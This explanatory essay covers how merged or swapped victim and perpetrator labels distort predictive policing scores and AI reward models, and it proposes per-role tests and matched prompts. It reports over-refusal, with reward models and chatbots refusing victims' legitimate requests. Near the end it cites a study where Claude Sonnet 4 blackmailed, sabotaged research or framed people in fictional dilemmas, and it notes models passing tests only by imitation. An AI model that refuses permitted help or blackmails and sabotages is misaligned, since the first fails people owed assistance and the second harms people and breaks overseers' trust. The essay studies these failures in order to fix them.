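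The trial shows that using the algorithm instead of human analysts did not noticeably change who was arrested. It is weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because any distortion that built up over months could have affected both methods. They alternated at random from day to day and presumably drew on the same crime records. The Markup also notes that PredPol's founders conducted the research.

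In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. Police became less equally distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight with PredPol's method, and in six with a simpler, older method based on recent crime. The feedback loop was less steady than in Ensign and colleagues' model, and sometimes weakened when crime patterns changed. When the simulation used all types of crime, police mostly shifted towards White neighbourhoods, so a loop doesn't always harm the group that people expect. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, and ignored any effect of police presence on crime.

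### Could the loop turn victims into suspects?

These studies all examine forecasts about places, where the danger is too much or too little policing. A merged label attached to people could also change whether they appear in police records as victims or perpetrators.

In the invented groups used earlier, A had 40 offenders and 120 people who had only been victims, while B had 80 offenders and 20 such victims. Suppose the police watch A closely because its merged score was higher. They catch half of the offenders in A but only a fifth of those in B. They also wrongly record a tenth of A's victims as suspects, perhaps after arriving at a fight and misjudging who started it.

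| | Group A (watched) | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders recorded as suspects | 20 | 16 |
| Victims wrongly recorded as suspects | 12 | 0 |
| **All recorded suspects** | **32** | **16** |

A now has twice as many recorded suspects as B, although B has twice as many offenders. If the police then dropped the merged label and trained a new model on suspects alone, that model would still rank A first. Even with no false records, A would have 20 suspects and B 16.

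The closest real measurement comes from Chicago's first list, which was based on a forecast of who would be killed. Saunders and colleagues estimated that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as similar people to be arrested for a shooting, but the estimate rests on only nine arrests, compared with five in the matched group. They knew the date of the shooting for only five of the nine, and one of those shootings happened before the list came out.

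People on the list also had more recorded contact with the police, but this didn't explain the extra arrests. If officers used the list to find suspects, as the police told the researchers, then predicting that someone would be a victim could lead to that person being recorded as a suspect, even without extra patrols. The arrests may still have been correct, since some victims are also offenders.

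*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis, hints that some arrests were weak. It estimates that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges, a difference that came mainly from people with earlier drug arrests. An acquittal doesn't prove that someone was innocent, let alone a victim. But the later Chicago models ignored verdicts, so an arrest could still raise a man's score even if he was acquitted.

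No published study appears to have followed people through the whole loop, in which a victim gets a high score, the high score leads to a mistaken suspect record, and that record enters the labels used to train a new model. Nobody seems to have even checked whether arrests prompted by one version of Chicago's model changed the scores in the next.

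## How can a score or a reward model be tested for this error?

Developers can test for this error by checking a model's accuracy on each role separately and against evidence from outside the records it was trained on. Ordinary validation on held-back cases does neither. If officers merged or swapped the roles in the training cases, they did the same in the test cases, so a model can score well by repeating the error. Research on how people and algorithms make decisions together often has the same weakness. Guerdan and colleagues found that such research typically measures accuracy against whatever labels the data contain, and that few experiments examine problems with the labels themselves.

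### One score, three results

A common measure of a risk score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the two invented groups used earlier, the merged-label model scores everyone in group A at 16% and everyone in group B at 10%. Its AUC depends on which outcome the tester checks.

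| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| Merged label | 0.57 |
| Victimisation | 0.65 |
| Offending | 0.41 |

For offending, a third of the 120 offenders are in A and 49% of the 1,880 non-offenders are in B, so an offender outranks a non-offender 16% of the time. They tie 50% of the time, and counting each tie as half brings the total to 41%.

Someone who checked the score only against the merged label would conclude that it was weak but better than guessing, when it is worse than guessing at finding offenders. Records that swap victims and offenders have the same effect. In the earlier example where officers made more mistakes about group D than about group C, the model's AUC is 0.54 measured against the officers' records and 0.41 measured against the truth.

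The AUC is useful here because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. But calculating it for each role requires knowing the roles of at least a sample of people. The merged records don't contain this information, so the test needs the same kind of outside investigation as the repairs described earlier.

### A statistical test of discriminant validity

Two AUCs can differ by chance, especially in a small sample. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a formal test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than outcomes it shouldn't predict, a property called discriminant validity.

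The analyst first names a permissible outcome, which is close to what the model is for, and an impermissible one. For a score meant to find offenders, these could be offending and victimisation. The analyst then sets aside some of the data and uses Platt scaling to recalibrate the score for each outcome. This fits one S-shaped curve that turns the score into a probability of offending, and another for the probability of victimisation.

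On the rest of the data, the analyst measures how far each person's two probabilities were from what happened, using squared error or logarithmic loss. The analyst then subtracts each person's error for offending from their error for victimisation, which gives a number that is positive if the model predicted offending better. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these numbers by size, ignoring their signs, and checks whether the positive ones have clearly higher ranks overall.

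The test starts from the assumption that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. The model passes only if the data would be very surprising under that assumption. If it doesn't pass, the result is inconclusive, because the model may lack discriminant validity or there may be too little data to show that it has it. An analyst who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes has to meet a stricter threshold, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

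If there are several permissible outcomes, the test ranks the model's errors on every outcome for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the largest error. Coston used this version on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades, with first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam as the permissible outcomes. The model passed when the impermissible outcome was gender but not when it was race. It had an AUC of 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.89 for whether a student was white, so the concern about race looks justified.

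The criminal justice example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Coston took re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome, and being under 25 and being Black as the impermissible ones. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. The p-value cutoff for passing was 0.025 because there were two tests. The p-value was close to 1 for age and just above the cutoff for race, at 0.0255, so both results were inconclusive.

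Coston stresses that even if COMPAS had passed the test, that wouldn't have shown it was sound, because re-arrest is a poor proxy for reoffending. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts would use the tool on them too.

The weakness of re-arrest as an outcome measure matters even more when records swap victim and perpetrator. If the test allows "recorded as the perpetrator" as the outcome, a model that has learned the officers' mistakes will predict it very well and may pass for that reason.

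### What if one role is rarer than the other?

The test gives the wrong answer for the two invented groups. With 2,000 people in the same proportions, the merged-label score easily passes as a predictor of offending rather than victimisation on either measure of error, even though it ranks offenders backwards.

The main reason is that offending is rarer. When few people have an outcome, a model that gives everyone a low probability will have a small average error even if it uses no information about them.

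| | Offending | Victimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 6% | 9% |
| Squared error if everyone gets the average rate | 0.0564 | 0.0819 |
| Squared error of the recalibrated score | 0.0560 | 0.0794 |
| Improvement | 0.7% | 3.1% |

Prediction error is lower for offending than for victimisation, but the score adds over four times as much to a prediction of victimisation as to one of offending. Recalibration also hides that the score ranks people backwards for offending. People with higher scores offend less, so the fitted curve slopes downwards, and the score does better on the test because of information that a police officer reading it would use the wrong way round.

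Coston calibrates separately for each outcome to keep differences in base rates from distorting the comparison. Without this step, the law school model would have appeared to pass on race, because its raw predictions centred on 50% while 93% of the students were white. But calibration can't remove the advantage that very rare or very common outcomes start with.

In one of Coston's results, about 8% of the law students came from the highest income category. The model's AUC was only 0.54 for high income, compared with 0.65 for final grades, but after calibration its error was lower for income in 92% of cases. Because the same share of students weren't in the top category, the model could have achieved this by giving everyone a low probability of high income.

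The COMPAS result for age may have the same explanation. If about 45% of the defendants were re-arrested and 21% were under 25, a score with no information would have a logarithmic loss about 0.17 lower for age than for re-arrest. The reported gap was 0.14, so on those assumptions COMPAS carried slightly more information about re-arrest than about age, as the AUCs also suggest.

An analyst can guard against this by comparing improvements over the average rate, as in the last row of the table, and by rejecting any score whose calibration curve slopes the wrong way. A simpler option is to compare the AUCs for the two roles and resample the data many times to see how much the difference varies. Coston's original test is less affected by this problem where victims and offenders are about equally common.

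### Matched prompts for reward models

A reward model scores text, so its developers can test it on prompts they write themselves, where they know whether the person asking is the victim or the perpetrator. Two prompts can tell the same story and change only that role. Suppose a man has hidden a tracker in his wife's car. She might ask, "My husband hid a tracker in my car. Where should I look?" He might ask, "I hid a tracker in my wife's car. Where will she look?"

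The developers then give the reward model the same two answers to each question: a list of common hiding places and a polite refusal. The list should score higher than the refusal for the wife and lower for the husband. Because the answers are identical, a general bias toward long answers, for example, can't explain a difference between the roles.

| Preferred answer for the wife | Preferred answer for the husband | Likely explanation |
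|---|---|---|
| List | Refusal | The reward model responds to the role |
| Refusal | Refusal | It penalises the topic |
| List | List | It rewards any informative answer |
| Refusal | List | It has the roles backwards |

A reward model that ignores the role will get one of the two questions right in every pair. Its overall accuracy will be 50%, the same as guessing. Measuring accuracy separately for each role distinguishes this error from guessing, because the model will be right every time for one role and wrong every time for the other.

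The scores themselves give more detail. For each question, let

m = r(list) − r(refusal)

where r is the reward model's score. If m is higher for the wife than for the husband, the reward model has noticed something about the role, even if it prefers a refusal in both cases.

Counting refusals can miss a partial response like this. Lyu and colleagues' requests from abusers varied in the relationship, the type of behaviour, the victim's past consent and how strongly she resisted. These details made little visible difference to the four most compliant chatbots, which almost never refused.

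The test cases should also vary in other details. If every victim is a frightened woman, a reward model could pass by recognising frightened women. Half of the pairs should reverse the genders, and some victims should sound calm or angry. Some cases should include a person who is both victim and perpetrator, such as a woman who found the tracker and then hit her husband.

### Who should write the labels?

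Even in a clear case, an ordinary rater may not recognise the best answer. Removing a tracker can alert the man who hid it, so a list of hiding places without a warning could put the wife in danger. Someone who works with abuse survivors would probably notice this, but another rater might prefer the shorter answer. Chew and colleagues note that labelling medical images or legal documents often takes specialist knowledge too.

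Some questions don't reveal whether the person asking is a victim or an abuser, and experts shouldn't have to guess. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) uses a language model to sort forum posts about stalking and harassment into "abuser", "victim" and "na", for posts where neither category clearly applies. The "na" label is useful, but it could cover posts whose author might be either, posts whose author is both, and posts unrelated to abuse. A reward model test should keep these cases apart, with "both" and "unclear" as separate labels.

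When a question is unclear, the better answer is one that would be acceptable no matter who asked, such as how to have your own car checked for a tracker. The developers can test whether the reward model scores that answer above both a flat refusal and advice on hiding a tracker.

### How many test cases are enough?

Overall accuracy says very little about a small group. Suppose victims' requests make up 3% of the comparisons in a test, and the reward model gets all of them wrong but is right 95% of the time elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is

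0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 92%

which most developers would be pleased with.

To estimate the accuracy for one role to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

comparisons for that role. This is the worst case, where the true accuracy is 50%. If it is 90%, about 140 are enough. The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, so 385 rewordings of the same ten stories would give a much less precise result.

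The nearest published test is smaller, with 110 prompts. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, balanced the prompts between people who want to manipulate someone and people who may be the target of manipulation. An attacker might ask for help making an urgent request for money "feel emotionally reasonable", while a victim might ask whether it is safe to move to a private app. The researchers counted harmful help to attackers and protective help to victims. With about 55 prompts on each side, the margin of error could be as much as 13 percentage points.

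They used the prompts to test an AI agent with and without a filter designed for harmful relationships. Compared with a general safety instruction, the filter raised the agent's rate of protective responses by 39 points and its refusal rate for manipulative requests by 34 points. An AI judge found no harmful help with the filter on. However, the filter used the judge's scores to decide which answers to block, so the judge was partly checking its own decisions. Independent human ratings would be stronger evidence.

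Balancing the roles is a big improvement on a single measure of harmfulness. But the published examples differ in much more than role, so they can't isolate the effect of role as matched pairs would. The study also tested an agent's answers, not a reward model's scores.

### What do reward model benchmarks cover?

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most of these areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing gives 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

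The safety part has 450 prompts. Malik and colleagues write that each comes with one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. In their example, someone wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the right answer is a refusal. A reward model that always preferred refusals, like the hypothetical one discussed earlier, would score extremely well on this part.

The researchers were also deliberately cautious where users might disagree about what a model should do. This makes sense for a general benchmark, but it probably excludes many of the unclear cases. Even if 3% of the safety prompts came from victims who deserved an answer, a model that got all of them wrong would lose only three points on safety and half a point on the final score, which averages the six areas.

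Other benchmarks test whether scores are affected by changes, most of which a reward model should ignore. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench varies the style and length of answers, ReWordBench adds changes such as typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench uses several languages. A test for confusing victims with perpetrators instead needs a small change in wording that should reverse the ranking. None of the benchmarks they describe appears to include such a test.

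The questions with several good answers are the closest to an "unclear" class. One asks for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores, both well above that of a wrong answer. Developers could use the same scoring for requests where several cautious answers are equally suitable.

### Does a good test result carry over to the chatbot?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs for some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

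The benchmark was much less informative when the researchers used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very low scores were a bad sign, but suitable reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because their base model was different from the chatbot's. Other benchmarks had the same problem.

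*R-Align* (2026) reports a more dramatic case, in which two reward models did about equally well on three benchmarks. The researchers trained a copy of the same language model against each, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. One copy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's performance collapsed.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It predicted later performance better than two rival benchmarks, but its rank correlation was only 0.26 with the results of choosing the best answer and 0.37 with those of reinforcement learning. These values appear to come from a comparison of just six reward models, so they are very imprecise.

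These studies all measured general quality, and none tested whether a reward model's failure on victims' requests carries over to the chatbot. Developers should therefore put the matched questions to the finished chatbot as well. Even if the reward model passes, the chatbot could still refuse victims' requests, for instance because it learned to do so from its other training data.

### What to do after a failure

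If a test is inconclusive, Coston advises developers to collect more test data first. If the result doesn't change, they should consider a different target for the model to predict. They can also train new models, but they have to count every model they try when setting the threshold for a pass. Repeatedly adjusting one model until it passes would make the test meaningless.

Developers of a reward model should look at the training comparisons before changing anything else. If raters had to guess who was asking, the prompts need more context. If raters preferred refusals even when a victim had explained her situation, people with relevant expertise should relabel those comparisons.

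Training a model on many examples like the ones it got wrong can work badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI always behaved well reduced this only to 15%.

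Training instead on responses in which the AI also discussed its values and reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. A similar improvement came from a much smaller and very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Models trained on imitations of the test improved on the test but less reliably elsewhere, which is dangerous because the test then stops revealing the problem.

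Kutasov and colleagues also tried using Anthropic's preference model, a kind of reward model, to select the training examples. This worked even worse than selecting examples of good behaviour. They think the preference model was a poor judge of how an AI should behave in such situations. The reward model apparently failed in a setting its training hadn't covered, although this case has nothing to do with victims and perpetrators.

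By analogy, developers could train a chatbot on answers that explain why the wife should hear where trackers are usually hidden and her husband shouldn't. Correct answers alone may fit several rules, such as "help anyone who sounds frightened" or "help people protect themselves", and an explanation could show which one the developers mean. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were first trained on documents describing different principles, then given identical final training, and they ended up with different values. Nobody appears to have tried either method on questions from victims and abusers.

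Some evidence also counts against relying on it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, an older reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on documents about AIs that behave badly, including the AI's reasons for its choice. The first copy behaved better on multiple-choice questions close to the training material. The copies differed little on most of the more realistic chat tests, and the one trained on bad behaviour did better on one of these tests. Their average results on tests of agents were also about the same.

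The experiments differ in their documents, models and later training, among other things, so OpenAI's result doesn't refute Anthropic's. But explanations clearly don't always help. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study how its models work internally, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

Developers should therefore test a retrained model on cases unlike its new training data. If they retrained it on cases of partners and car trackers, they could test it on a pensioner whose son controls her bank account, or a boy whose gang won't let him leave. They should also keep some of these cases out of all future training, so the test still works when they next change the model.
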